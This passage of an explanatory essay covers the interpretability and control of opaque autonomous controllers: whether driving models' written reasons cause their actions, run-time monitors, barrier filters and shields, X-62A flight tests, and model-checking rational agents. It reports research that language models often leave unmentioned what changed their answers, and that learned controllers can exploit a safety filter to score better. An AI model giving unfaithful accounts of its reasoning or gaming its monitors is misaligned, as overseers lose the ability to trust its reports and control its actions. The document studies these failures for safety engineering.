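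If these findings carry over to driving networks, investigators could examine a network's individual neurons after a crash without first training a second network, which can introduce its own errors. But Cammarata's estimate comes from a language model, and a neuron's main function may not be its only one. An investigator who finds a neuron that represents "brake lights ahead" still has to switch it off and rerun the crash to learn whether it affected what the controller did.

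### Models that write out their reasons

Some recent models produce an explanation in words. NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo generates a short account of the situation before it outputs a path. The account might be that the car is slowing down because a cyclist is moving into its lane. An investigator can understand this immediately, and it seems to give all three answers: what the car registered, what determined its action and what the action was meant to achieve.

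The text may still have little effect on the path. The model computes both from the same images, so it could choose the path directly from the images and separately generate a plausible explanation. NVIDIA reported in 2025 that further training had improved the agreement between Alpamayo's text and its actions by 37%. Agreement is useful, since there is an obvious fault if the model outputs "stop" and the car drives on, but it doesn't show that the text caused the action.

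*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Xurui Song and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the written reasoning of driving models affects the paths they plan. The researchers trained models to reason in writing and then plan a path, and removed parts of the information to see how planning changed. Planning scores fell sharply without the car's own motion and route data, but hardly changed without the written reasoning. During planning, the models' attention, a measure of which inputs they draw on, also went mainly to the motion and route data, so the text was largely a by-product in these models. The result may depend on the task, because a car's recent motion is often enough to predict its next few seconds. The reasoning may matter more in unusual situations.

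Results from robot experiments are more mixed. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues investigated why robot models perform better when they write out intermediate steps in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025). Learning to write the steps improved the models' internal representations, and some of the benefit remained when the robot skipped the writing during operation, which made it about three times as fast. But using the written steps while choosing an action also helped. The written steps can therefore influence a robot's actions, but a model's better performance after learning to write them does not prove that they do.

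An investigator can test a particular case by editing the model's text. If the model generated "the light is green" and the car drove on, the investigator changes "green" to "red", leaves the image unchanged and runs the model again. If the car still drives on, the sentence did not cause it to do so. If the car stops, the sentence can control the action, though the text may omit another factor that also mattered.

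Language models often leave out what influenced their answers when they explain them. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested this by adding hints to questions. In cases where the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time. A network's written explanation is therefore weaker evidence of why it acted than a rational agent's report of the beliefs and plans it acted on.

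### Whether reliability is enough

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London argued that proven reliability matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser although its mechanism is uncertain. They relied on evidence that the treatments worked, while plausible theories about mechanisms have often misled doctors. London thinks that insisting on a readable system when an opaque one is more accurate may cause avoidable harm. The same argument applies to cars. If an opaque controller causes far fewer injuries than human drivers do, refusing to use it until someone can explain it leads to injuries that it would have prevented.

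Evidence also supports Lipton's doubt about people's explanations of their own decisions. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when asked, almost all denied that it had influenced them. A driver's account of why he braked may be just as unreliable.

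London's argument, like the comparison with driving tests, is strongest for a controller with a long record. But reliability figures do not help much with finding a fault. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of these, and the Uber car struck something in only two. Nothing in that record showed that the software could not predict a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. An engineer could have found this fault by reading the software's rules before the crash, or from a single log after it.

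Responsibility also depends on more than a failure rate. A driver who presses the accelerator to the floor, a company that delays emergency braking and an engineer who overlooks a rare situation have done different things, even if the crashes look alike. The comparison with the shoppers is a weaker objection here, because an investigator can check a driver's story against the log, as happened in Katy. For this work, investigators mostly need records of actions and decisions, and they rarely need to interpret individual neurons.

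Explanation matters most when conditions change and the existing test record may no longer apply. Suppose engineers suspect that a network recognises a vehicle ahead mainly by its tail lights. They first have to check this by covering the lights in recorded images and seeing whether the network still detects the vehicle. If the explanation holds, they can expect trouble with an unlit trailer or in thick dust, and test those cases before anyone meets them on the road. Relying on a heat map that looks the same when the network's weights are randomised could lead them to test the wrong conditions.

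## Limiting an opaque controller while it runs

An engineer who can't prove a controller safe or explain its choices can still limit what it does with a run-time monitor, a simple, checked component that observes the controller in operation and can override it. The engineer then has to prove only that the monitor acts in time and that a fallback, such as full braking, then keeps the machine safe.

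Monitors of this kind already protect human pilots. In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an automatic system predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed no information about why the pilot was failing to pull up.

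A monitor can treat a neural network in the same way. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety proof does not get harder as the main controller grows, and that engineers do not have to repeat it when they retrain or otherwise change the controller.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture of the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues. It has three parts:

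- An untrusted controller runs the machine in normal operation. It can be a neural network or anything else.
- A trusted controller, simple enough to prove, keeps the machine safe if it takes over.
- A switching rule determines when it takes over.

Purdue University's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's work, gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose flight control software pairs a sophisticated new controller with a second one based on the older 747. The trusted controller can be much less capable than the untrusted one because, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises, it only has to maintain or recover safety. A car's fallback, for example, may be able to stop the car but not drive it anywhere.

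The system has to switch to the fallback before the machine breaks a limit, while the fallback can still keep it safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The switching rule therefore has to check whether the fallback would still work after anything the untrusted controller might do before the next check.

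*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching rule the key challenge in the design. Its method for autonomous vehicles computes a short-term reachable set while the vehicle is moving. The method assumes that the other vehicle will keep its speed and direction during that time, which is false if its driver swerves or brakes suddenly.

In the original design, the fallback stays in command permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a rule for handing control back and retrained the network after it had produced a potentially unsafe command. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to prove the fallback safe in advance. Its fallback proposes a sequence of commands, and the monitor checks that sequence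 before letting the untrusted controller act. If the check fails, the machine follows the last sequence that passed. In simulations, groups of F-16s under neural controllers avoided every collision, although the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands.

### When the monitor must brake

For the car approaching a stationary obstacle, the fallback is full braking. Suppose that t seconds pass between the monitor's check and full braking, and that the car keeps its speed v during that time. If the brakes then slow it by a, the monitor must act no later than at the distance

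d = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 20 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 s and braking of 8 m/s², the stopping distance is 10 + 25 = 35 m. On a wet road where braking reaches only 4 m/s², it is 10 + 50 = 60 m.

The proof depends on its assumptions about the road, the sensor and the car's speed. If the monitor is set for a dry road and the road is wet, it acts 35 m from the obstacle, the brakes take hold at 25 m, and the car hits the obstacle at 14 m/s. If the road is dry but the sensor overestimates the distance by 5 m, the car hits it at 9 m/s. The proof assumes that the car's speed is constant during the delay before braking. A faulty controller that accelerates at 3 m/s² during that delay raises the distance needed to stop on a dry road from 35 to 39 m.

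An engineer could assume the worst case and always switch at 60 m, but on a dry road the monitor would then take over unnecessarily. The small braking network commands 4.1 m/s² at 50 m, which is enough to stop the car. Measuring the friction would help avoid this, but the proof would then also depend on that measurement.

### Filters and shields

Simplex switches from no intervention to full intervention. A barrier filter changes each command as little as it can. For the braking car it can reuse the barrier function B = v²/12 − d, which is negative at safe states. If a_want is the braking the controller asks for, the filter chooses the braking a that solves

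minimise (a − a_want)², subject to dB/dt ≤ −γ·B

where γ is a positive number that the designer picks. Well inside the safe region B is far below zero, so the condition lets B rise quickly. The permitted rate shrinks to nothing as B approaches zero, so B never crosses it. For the car, B changes at the rate v·(1 − a/6), and the condition becomes

a ≥ 6 · (1 − γ·(d − v²/12)/v)

With γ = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the filter requires no braking beyond 53 m, at least 1 m/s² at 50 m, 4 m/s² at 40 m and 6 m/s² at 33 m. At 50 m it leaves the network's command of 4.1 m/s² unchanged, but it would raise a command of zero to 1 m/s². When the filter has to adjust several commands at once, such as steering and braking, it solves a small optimisation problem at every step. The guarantee requires brakes that can deliver 6 m/s², so it fails on the wet road.

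A shield does a similar job for a controller that picks from a short list of actions. Its designer builds a model with finitely many states, works backwards from the crashes to find every state where a crash is unavoidable, and removes any action that leads to one of those states. *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2021) lists shields among the ways to make reinforcement learning safe.

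Suppose a toy car moves along a row of cells. At each tick it can raise its speed by one cell per tick, keep it or lower it by one, and then it moves. Braking from speed s takes it through s(s − 1)/2 more cells. At speed 2 with four free cells ahead, the shield checks each action:

| Action | New speed | Free cells left | Cells needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 3 | 1 | 3 | Removed |
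| Keep speed | 2 | 2 | 1 | Allowed |
| Brake | 1 | 3 | 0 | Allowed |

If the network scores "accelerate" highest and "keep speed" next, and the shield blocks the first but allows the second, the car keeps its speed. This works however the network produced the scores. Braking in any state that passes the shield's test leads to another state that passes, so there is always at least one action the shield allows.

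### Learned controllers in a fighter jet

The most demanding published use of such limits is on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, learned controllers flew it on 12 test flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. Some practised long-range combat against a simulated opponent. Others practised dogfighting and came from the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that four developers supplied the dogfighting software, and that the flights revealed no major problems but some differences from simulation.

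The dogfighting controllers had learned from billions of simulated runs. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the early simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure, and the developers added one before the live flights.

In flight, the main safeguard was a system of "safety trips" from the late 1990s, which monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. This is close to a Simplex design with a human as the final fallback. Bill Gray, the test school's chief test pilot, called a trip "disconcerting" because the situation still seems to be getting worse for a moment afterwards. The engineers left the trips unchanged when they installed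 the learned controllers. Gray said every test flight had counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16.

TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes the trips as part of the learned software, but the Air Force Research Laboratory and The Air Current both say they are in the aircraft. The difference matters because the developers rewrote the learned software almost daily. The official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), reports more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight. An official told the laboratory that the design of the trips let a team fly a controller, update it and fly it again within hours. If the trips had been part of the learned software, the team would have had to check them again after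 each update.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The tests began with defensive manoeuvres and ended with the aircraft flying nose to nose, as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 mph. At that speed an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds, which leaves a safety pilot little time to correct a late mistake. Separate safety requirements covered collision avoidance and combat training rules. The Defense Department said that the team had trained and tested the controllers to comply "in advance of formal verification methods" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*, 2024), so the evidence for those requirements was a test record rather than a proof.

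The safety pilots could disconnect the controller independently, but never did so during the dogfights. The programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they did not have to take over during the earlier flights either. By the rule of three, 21 flights without a takeover are consistent with needing one as often as about every seventh flight, and no single version of the software flew all 21. The count covers only the pilots' own interventions, not any automatic trips set off when a controller came too close to a limit.

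### Later flights

In September 2024 the same aircraft carried a filter called Guardrails, which Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, believe was the first barrier-function controller on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. It supervised human pilots, who deliberately tried to break the limits in 14 tests over five flights. The filter repeatedly simulates a level 180-degree turn from the aircraft's current state and computes h, the smallest margin by which that escape would succeed. It then mixes two commands:

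command = (1 − λ)·pilot + λ·escape, with λ = e^(−βh)

where β is a positive number that sets how early the filter becomes active. At a large margin λ is almost zero and the pilot flies normally. When βh is 0.7, each side contributes about half, and at h = 0 the escape has full control. Unlike the filter for the braking car, this one does not look for the smallest change. Finding it would require calculating how the margin responds to each part of the aircraft's state, which takes too much computation for a detailed aircraft model.

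Guardrails kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and out of a forbidden area. But the aircraft exceeded its acceleration limit of 4 g by a fraction of a g, because its real actuators behave in more complicated ways than the model's. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee from a model is invalid when the real system deviates significantly from that model. Here the overshoot was small enough that a slightly lower limit in the software would have kept the aircraft within 4 g.

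These tests did not apply the filter to a learned controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had applied it to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only on a simulated X-62A.

Learned controllers have since been tested on other tasks. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports more than 100 test points with a controller that dodges missiles. As before, it was updated within hours and pilots could disengage it. In April 2026, another controller used a live infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the school also tested extra safety rules that month to keep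 an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its user.

In July 2026 a learned controller flew an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet. DARPA (2026) says the conversion left the jet's core software unchanged and that the pilot can move between human and AI control with one switch. Pilots stay in the cockpit to monitor the controller (DVIDS, *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*, 2026).

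### How monitors go wrong

A monitor can interfere with a controller that is working correctly. Suppose the car brakes at a steady 4 m/s² from 50 m away, which would stop it at the intended point. When it is 8 m away and travelling at 8 m/s, the dry-road switching rule gives 4 + 4 = 8 m and triggers full braking. The car stops abruptly, more than 2 m short. The rule is correct for a car that may hold its speed during the delay, but this car was already braking. The barrier filter also begins to intervene at 8 m, but it increases the braking gradually from 4 m/s².

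Guardrails became active relatively far from the altitude floor, and when a pilot kept pushing towards the limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control moved between the pilot and the filter. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bouncing by giving the filter more authority, but they wanted the pilot to keep some control. Designers who fear false alarms may also weaken a safety system, as Uber did in Tempe when it delayed emergency braking by a second.

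The fallback may be dangerous in traffic. Suppose two cars are travelling 15 m apart at 20 m/s, and the rear driver takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking at 8 m/s². If the monitor brakes the front car at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at a relative speed of 12 m/s. If the monitor brakes it at 4 m/s² instead, the rear car stops 10 m behind it. Either braking rate would satisfy a proof that covers only the obstacle ahead. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre, and a climb away from the ground could lead towards another aircraft.

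Perception errors can make the controller and its monitor fail together. If glare hides a stationary lorry from the camera, a monitor that uses the same camera to measure distance will also miss it. A separate radar avoids this failure, but it can register a metal plate as an obstacle. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, the car will brake for false alarms from both, but if both must detect an obstacle, the car won't brake when either one misses it. The safety trips on the X-62A avoid much of this difficulty when they check the aircraft's own motion, which its instruments measure without recognising objects.

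A learned controller can also come to rely on its filter. Suppose a car's controller is trained with the filter on, and the score rewards short journeys and penalises only collisions. Driving at full speed until the filter brakes then scores better than slowing down early. The trained car crashes without the filter, despite its clean record with it. Builders can discourage this by deducting points each time the filter intervenes, and can check for it by running the controller in simulation with the filter off.

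This reliance matters because no monitor works every time. If the monitor's failures are independent of the controller's, then

accident rate = rate of dangerous commands × chance that the monitor misses one

If a controller issues a dangerous command once every 1,000 hours and its monitor misses one in 1,000 of them, an accident happens about once in a million hours. If training with the filter leads the controller to issue a dangerous command every hour, the same monitor allows an accident every 1,000 hours. Both figures assume that the controller and monitor fail independently, so glare that affects both makes accidents more frequent still. Hobbs and colleagues therefore intend monitors to add to confidence in the main controller, not to replace that confidence.

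Intervention rates are therefore as important as accident rates, but the flight tests provide little useful data on them. The safety pilots on the X-62A never intervened. In the Guardrails tests, pilots were trying to trigger the filter, so those tests do not show how often it would intervene in normal flying.

### Which part of control remains difficult

Fisher, Dennis and Webster's claim that opaque systems are very difficult to control is weakest when control means keeping a machine within stated limits. The X-62A flew under controllers whose code changed almost daily, while the system that kept it within its flight limits stayed the same. Engineers can keep a machine within limits without understanding its controller if they can define the limits in terms of measured quantities, model the machine well enough and find a fallback that works, and these conditions are no harder to meet when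 the controller is opaque.

A monitor does much more to prevent unsafe actions than to make the machine do its job well. A car that never hits anything may still wait at a junction for a minute or take the wrong exit, and no barrier function will correct either fault. Some limits also conflict. With an obstacle ahead and another car close behind, the monitor may have to choose between braking hard and changing lanes, and an investigator will want to know the reason for the choice.

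Fisher told Muehlhauser that roboticists increasingly seemed to be adding a "monitor" or "governor" to assess the safety or ethics of an action before the robot takes it. He suggested that this component could be seen as another agent that makes high-level decisions about what to permit or block. A monitor that has to weigh one danger against another needs more than a stopping-distance formula, and its decisions then have to be open to inspection and proof.

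## Moving the important decisions into a readable program

A monitor that has to weigh one danger against another is already making decisions. In their 2013 article, Fisher, Dennis and Webster go further and address opacity by giving all the high-level decisions to a readable program. In an unmanned aircraft, this program picks the destination and an autopilot flies there. The program acts again only when a new decision is needed, such as after a fault or a change of destination. The aircraft can still use neural networks, evolved controllers and feedback formulas, but only to carry out decisions.

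Engineers can then analyse the decision program with logic, the control layer with mathematics and simulation, and the hardware with real-world tests. Logical analysis is feasible because the program deals with few distinct situations. Altitude and speed can take infinitely many values, but a decision to divert may depend only on whether fuel is low. In the satellite software of Dennis and colleagues, a separate component turns readings such as a fuel pressure of 65.3 into statements such as "a thruster is broken".

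### Beliefs, goals and plans

The decision program is a rational agent. Its beliefs are stored statements about itself and its surroundings, which can be false. Its goals are statements it has to make true. Its plans are rules, usually written in advance, for reaching goals or responding to events. Its intentions are goals for which it has already selected a plan. These words are metaphors, and Webster, Cameron and colleagues stress in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* that using them does not attribute human mental states to the software.

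Dennis and colleagues wrote a small agent for cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front. In plain notation, one of its plans is:

goal(at speed limit) : believe(safe), not believe(driver brakes), not believe(driver accelerates) ← accelerate, wait

The part before the colon triggers the plan, the middle part gives the conditions, and the actions follow the arrow. Another plan brakes when the belief "safe" disappears, unless the driver is already braking.

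The agent applies its plans in a loop called the reasoning cycle. Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018), in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, describe the cycle of their own agent language:

1. Update the beliefs from sensors and messages.
2. Compare them with the previous beliefs. Each belief that has appeared or disappeared is an event.
3. Find the plans that these events trigger and whose conditions hold.
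4. Choose one plan for each event and add it to the intentions.
5. Carry out the next action of every plan in progress.

Suppose the car in front slows down and the gap becomes too short. The agent loses the belief "safe", which triggers the braking plan, and the agent sends a braking command to the car's control system. If the agent logs each cycle, an investigator can see what it registered and which plan it followed. The investigator can also see that losing "safe" caused the braking, because the plan would not have started if the agent had kept that belief.

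### Every combination of perceptions

Dennis and colleagues use the model checker AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) to prove properties of such an agent. A model checker explores all executions of a program to see whether a property always holds. AJPF runs the agent's actual code on a modified Java virtual machine, which can return to an earlier point and try a different branch. If an execution violates the property, AJPF reports that execution as a counterexample.

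The agent also needs input from its environment, which AJPF cannot run. Dennis and colleagues therefore read the code, list every belief that the sensors could produce, and supply these beliefs at random. AJPF treats each random choice as a branch and explores every outcome. Dennis's later paper *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, which has the same title as the 2013 article, gives a minimal example. A robot has two plans, to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and to follow a path if it believes there is one. Each perception can be present or absent, which gives four combinations. If the robot perceives both an obstacle and a path, it stops only if the stopping plan has priority. Dennis reports that wrong priorities of this kind are typical of the errors the method finds.

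The cruise-control agent has four possible perceptions: that it is safe to accelerate, that the car is at the speed limit, that the driver is braking and that the driver is accelerating. They form 16 combinations, and a new one can arrive after every action, so three actions allow 16³ = 4,096 sequences. AJPF does not have to follow each sequence to its end, because many of them lead to the same state. Dennis and colleagues proved that

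always: if the agent accelerates, it believes that it is safe to do so

A reader can nearly see this from the code, since every plan that accelerates has "safe" among its conditions. But a belief might change after the agent chooses a plan and before it acts. In their satellite checks, Dennis and colleagues let perceptions change only when the agent acted. This kept the search small but left out information that arrives while the agent is still choosing.

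### Rescue robots and satellites

In the simplest case study, a robot searches a 3 × 3 grid for a person buried under rubble. Dennis and colleagues proved that if the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. They also proved that if it never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited all nine squares.

Neither result guarantees that the robot finds anyone. To prove that it does, Dennis and colleagues added three assumptions: the robot is always where it believes it is, its sensors detect a person exactly when it and the person are in the same square, and the person does not move. If the robot never saw the person, it would visit every square, including the person's, where its sensors would detect them, so it must find them. The argument fails if the person can move, because the two might never be in the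 same square at the same time.

The satellite software was a more realistic test, because its developers had not written it with proofs in mind. They had already tried it in simulation and on a physical test rig. Each satellite has three thrusters with two fuel lines each, and its agent has to take up a position in a formation and switch fuel lines if one breaks. These are some of the results, from a dual-core laptop:

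| What AJPF explored | What it proved | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no faults | The agent ends up believing it is holding its position, if its route plans succeed | 33 | 10 s |
| One satellite, one thruster can break | The same, if switching fuel lines always cures the fault | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| One satellite, all three thrusters can break | The agent comes to believe either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
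| Leader of four satellites forming a line | The leader ends up believing they have formed it, if all four respond | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Leader changing a square into a line | After believing in the square, the leader ends up believing in the line, if all four respond | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

AJPF needed between 0.15 and 1.2 seconds per state. At that pace, a million states would take somewhere between two days and two weeks.

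The failed proofs were at least as useful, because they exposed gaps that simulation and testing had not revealed. Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe a satellite that a broken fuel line can knock off its path. They tried to prove that, under suitable conditions, its agent would always return it to the path, but failed. If an order to move elsewhere arrived during the recovery, the agent's goals and plans could interact so that the satellite tried to go to two places at once. Dennis and colleagues also had to add plans for other unusual sequences, such as a fuel line that fails again just after the agent has fixed the thruster.

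The developers had written this code themselves and could read every line, but they missed errors that an exhaustive search found. Readability helped afterwards, because a developer who knows which plans conflict can change only those plans.

### An aircraft and the Rules of the Air

Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, checked an agent with 44 plans against three of the UK's Rules of the Air:

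- When two aircraft approach head-on and might collide, each turns right.
- Near an aerodrome, an aircraft makes all turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- An aircraft does not taxi without permission.

The first two rules conflict when another aircraft approaches head-on near an aerodrome. The agent resolves this by giving collision avoidance priority over navigation. To test the method, Webster and colleagues removed that priority, so that the aircraft would begin to turn right and then turn left. AJPF found the fault when it checked the first rule.

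Webster and colleagues then made the agent behave more like a good pilot. If an oncoming aircraft starts to roll to its left, turning right could cause the collision the rule is meant to prevent, so the new version turns left. That breaks the literal rule, so they had to rewrite the property to account for the other aircraft's intention. The agent satisfied the new property, but only people could decide whether it was the right one.

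Later work by Webster, Cameron and colleagues extended the list to 23 properties, including some based on interviews about what competent pilots do. AJPF found that a version of the agent violated one requirement, and the researchers corrected the code and checked it again. Translating the rules into logic loses some detail. Three separate rules about avoiding collisions became the same formula: if the agent believes that another aircraft is on a collision course, it will eventually believe that it has entered its emergency-avoidance phase. The formula does not mention a right turn, which is left to the route planner. Because "eventually" sets no deadline, an agent that reacted a minute late would pass.

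Dennis acknowledges that AJPF's property language cannot express such time limits. For a platoon of cars on a motorway, Dennis and co-workers used AJPF to prove that a car never starts to join unless it believes the leader has agreed. They used UPPAAL, a model checker for timed systems, to prove that by the time a car receives the leader's agreement, the car next to the gap has made room. Together, these proofs show that a car never starts to join before there is space for it.

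### Proving choices instead of outcomes

Most of these proofs are about what the agent believes and chooses. Fisher, Dennis and Webster aim to show that the agent never intends an option it believes will lead to something bad, which they call the most crucial aspect of verifying an autonomous system. An ordinary safety proof would instead show that nothing bad ever happens.

Their practical reason is that nobody has a perfect model of the world, so nobody can prove what an action will lead to, but the agent's choices can be checked completely. They also compare the agent with people, whom we consider safe if they competently choose the safest option given what they know. Finally, they want to separate accidental from deliberate danger, because few safeguards can protect people from a "vindictive" robot.

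The last reason is weaker than it looks, because a run-time monitor limits a machine's actions regardless of why it chose them, and a programmer is unlikely to write a plan to hurt someone. The X-62A flight tests depended on this kind of monitoring. The proof is more useful against mistakes such as the missing priority in the aircraft, where the agent has the right belief but still does the wrong thing.

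The more serious objection is that many accidents begin with a false belief. In Tempe, Uber's software did not predict that the woman would cross until it was too late. A rational agent with the same information would have believed the road was clear, and it could have driven on without choosing anything it believed to be unsafe. An agent that never believed anything to be unsafe would also satisfy this property, however badly it drove. In a layered system, beliefs about pedestrians and obstacles often come from neural networks, so a proof about the agent does not cover the most opaque part of the system.

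A proof of the agent's choices could have exposed Uber's one-second braking delay, if someone had required the car to brake as soon as it believed a collision was imminent. But the delay probably mattered less than the failed prediction.

Readable rules can also expose a bad specification, even when the proof succeeds. Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017), in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, built an agent for a simulated taxi on a grid. They proved that when a collision is unavoidable, the agent chooses an obstacle that will do little damage to the taxi if there is one, and otherwise one that will do moderate damage if there is one. Their grid contained only fixed obstacles, but on a real road this rule would favour hitting a pedestrian over hitting a wall. A person reading the rule can see this problem, even though model checking correctly shows that the agent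 obeys it.

### Checking the assumptions on the road

Dennis deals with false beliefs by stating what the proof assumes about the world and checking those assumptions while the machine operates. For the cruise-control agent, Dennis and co-workers assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once. These assumptions exclude six of the 16 combinations of perceptions. For one property, this cut the search from 4,906 states to 1,677 and the time from 32 minutes to just over 8.

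They generated a run-time monitor from the same description of the assumptions, then removed the part of the program that stopped the driver from accelerating when it was unsafe. Without that part, the program was correct only if drivers behaved as assumed. In a motorway simulation, a driver accelerated at the wrong moment, and the monitor raised a warning. In a real car, the warning could trigger a fail-safe or hand control to a person, if there was still time.

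This deals with some false assumptions, but only those visible in the agent's inputs. For example, a monitor can detect that both pedals are pressed. But if a camera misses a lorry and the agent receives the belief "safe", the inputs are consistent and the monitor reports nothing. Detecting that error requires an independent measurement, such as radar, which is subject to the same false alarms and shared failures as any monitor.

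Another way to connect beliefs to the world is to combine proofs. Other researchers had already proved that cars in a lane will not collide if each accelerates only when its distance from the car in front satisfies a certain formula, and otherwise brakes. Dennis and colleagues showed that their agent accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. If that belief is true whenever the agent holds it, the agent meets the earlier proof's condition for accelerating. A verifier could do the same for a small neural network by proving that it never commands acceleration at an unsafe distance. The argument does not require a readable agent, though readability makes it easier to follow.

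Dennis and co-workers also give each component of a rescue rover a contract, which states what the component assumes and what it guarantees. They then use logic to derive a property of the whole rover from these contracts. The proofs are again incomplete, because the contract for the agent that chooses where to search covers any set of positions, but AJPF checked it only for particular sets.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster divide verification into showing that the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs and finding out how accurate those beliefs are. Their article deals with the first task, so "most crucial" is hard to defend for preventing accidents in a system with unreliable perception. The claim is more convincing for assigning responsibility, since investigators can use the proof and a log together to distinguish a bad choice from bad information.

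### How large can the agent be?

Fisher told Muehlhauser that he wants to keep the agent as small as possible because proofs scale badly as the number of rules grows. He hoped that a good logical language would reduce 100,000 rules to 1,000, or even 100.

Each rule stays relatively transparent on its own, as he says. But the satellite tried to go to two places because of how its goals and plans interacted, and the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of rules. The aircraft's 44 plans form 946 pairs, 1,000 rules form about half a million, and 100,000 form about 5 billion. No one can read through that many, so a very large agent would be transparent only in the sense that an investigator could find the rule behind a particular action.

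Proof becomes harder because each additional yes-or-no perception doubles the number of combinations that can arrive after an action. Checking is also slow partly because of the tool, AJPF, which Izzo and colleagues fault for executing every possible path. Their own agent language treats goals as a kind of belief, and its programs translate automatically into models for PRISM, a checker that can also calculate probabilities. Webster and colleagues wrote a simpler version of their aircraft program for the model checker Spin, which checked a rule in milliseconds where AJPF took minutes or hours. The simpler version had no explicit beliefs or goals, so the comparison does not show how fast Spin would be on the full agent.

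Fisher also called formal verification quite costly, and part of that cost is expert labour. Language models can now reduce this labour by writing formal proofs for a computer to check.

AJPF already runs automatically and is limited by computing time, so language models will not make it faster. But they could make a different kind of proof practical. To show that an agent never accelerates unless it believes this is safe, one can prove that the property holds at the start and that no plan can break it. For 100,000 plans, that takes roughly 100,000 small arguments, however many combinations of perceptions there are. People would rarely have had the patience to write them all, but a language model can, and a simple program can check the result. Properties about what eventually happens need more ingenuity, because they depend on many plans working together.

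Fisher's limit on the size of an agent therefore looks less firm. Easier proofs help less with a large neural network, because its weights cannot be checked one at a time in the same way. People also still have to choose which properties to prove. A crash caused by a memory error is a fault in almost any program, but someone has to define what an aircraft should do when two rules conflict. A proof about the agent's code also does not ensure that the agent's beliefs are true.

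### Asking a robot why it can't

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, written in 2022 and posted online in 2026) applies the same division to explanation. Its example is a wheeled rover that patrols a store of low-level radioactive waste in steel drums. The rover measures radiation at a series of waypoints, keeps a set distance from the drums and avoids areas of high radiation if it can.

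A rational agent chooses where the rover goes, and machine learning is limited to narrower jobs such as recognising objects. A second program, the explainer, stores the sensor data, the beliefs drawn from them and the plan that each event triggered. All information passes through these two programs, or at least reaches them when it reaches other components, so that no decision can depend on information the explainer never received.

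If the rover goes to waypoint C instead of B and its operator asks why, the explainer can report that the sensors detected an obstacle on the way to B and that the rover must not hit obstacles. Because the agent's reason depends on the classifier's output being correct, the explainer can also show the camera image so that the operator can check whether the obstacle was real. The explanation cites the belief that triggered the change of plan, unlike the text that a driving model generates alongside its path.

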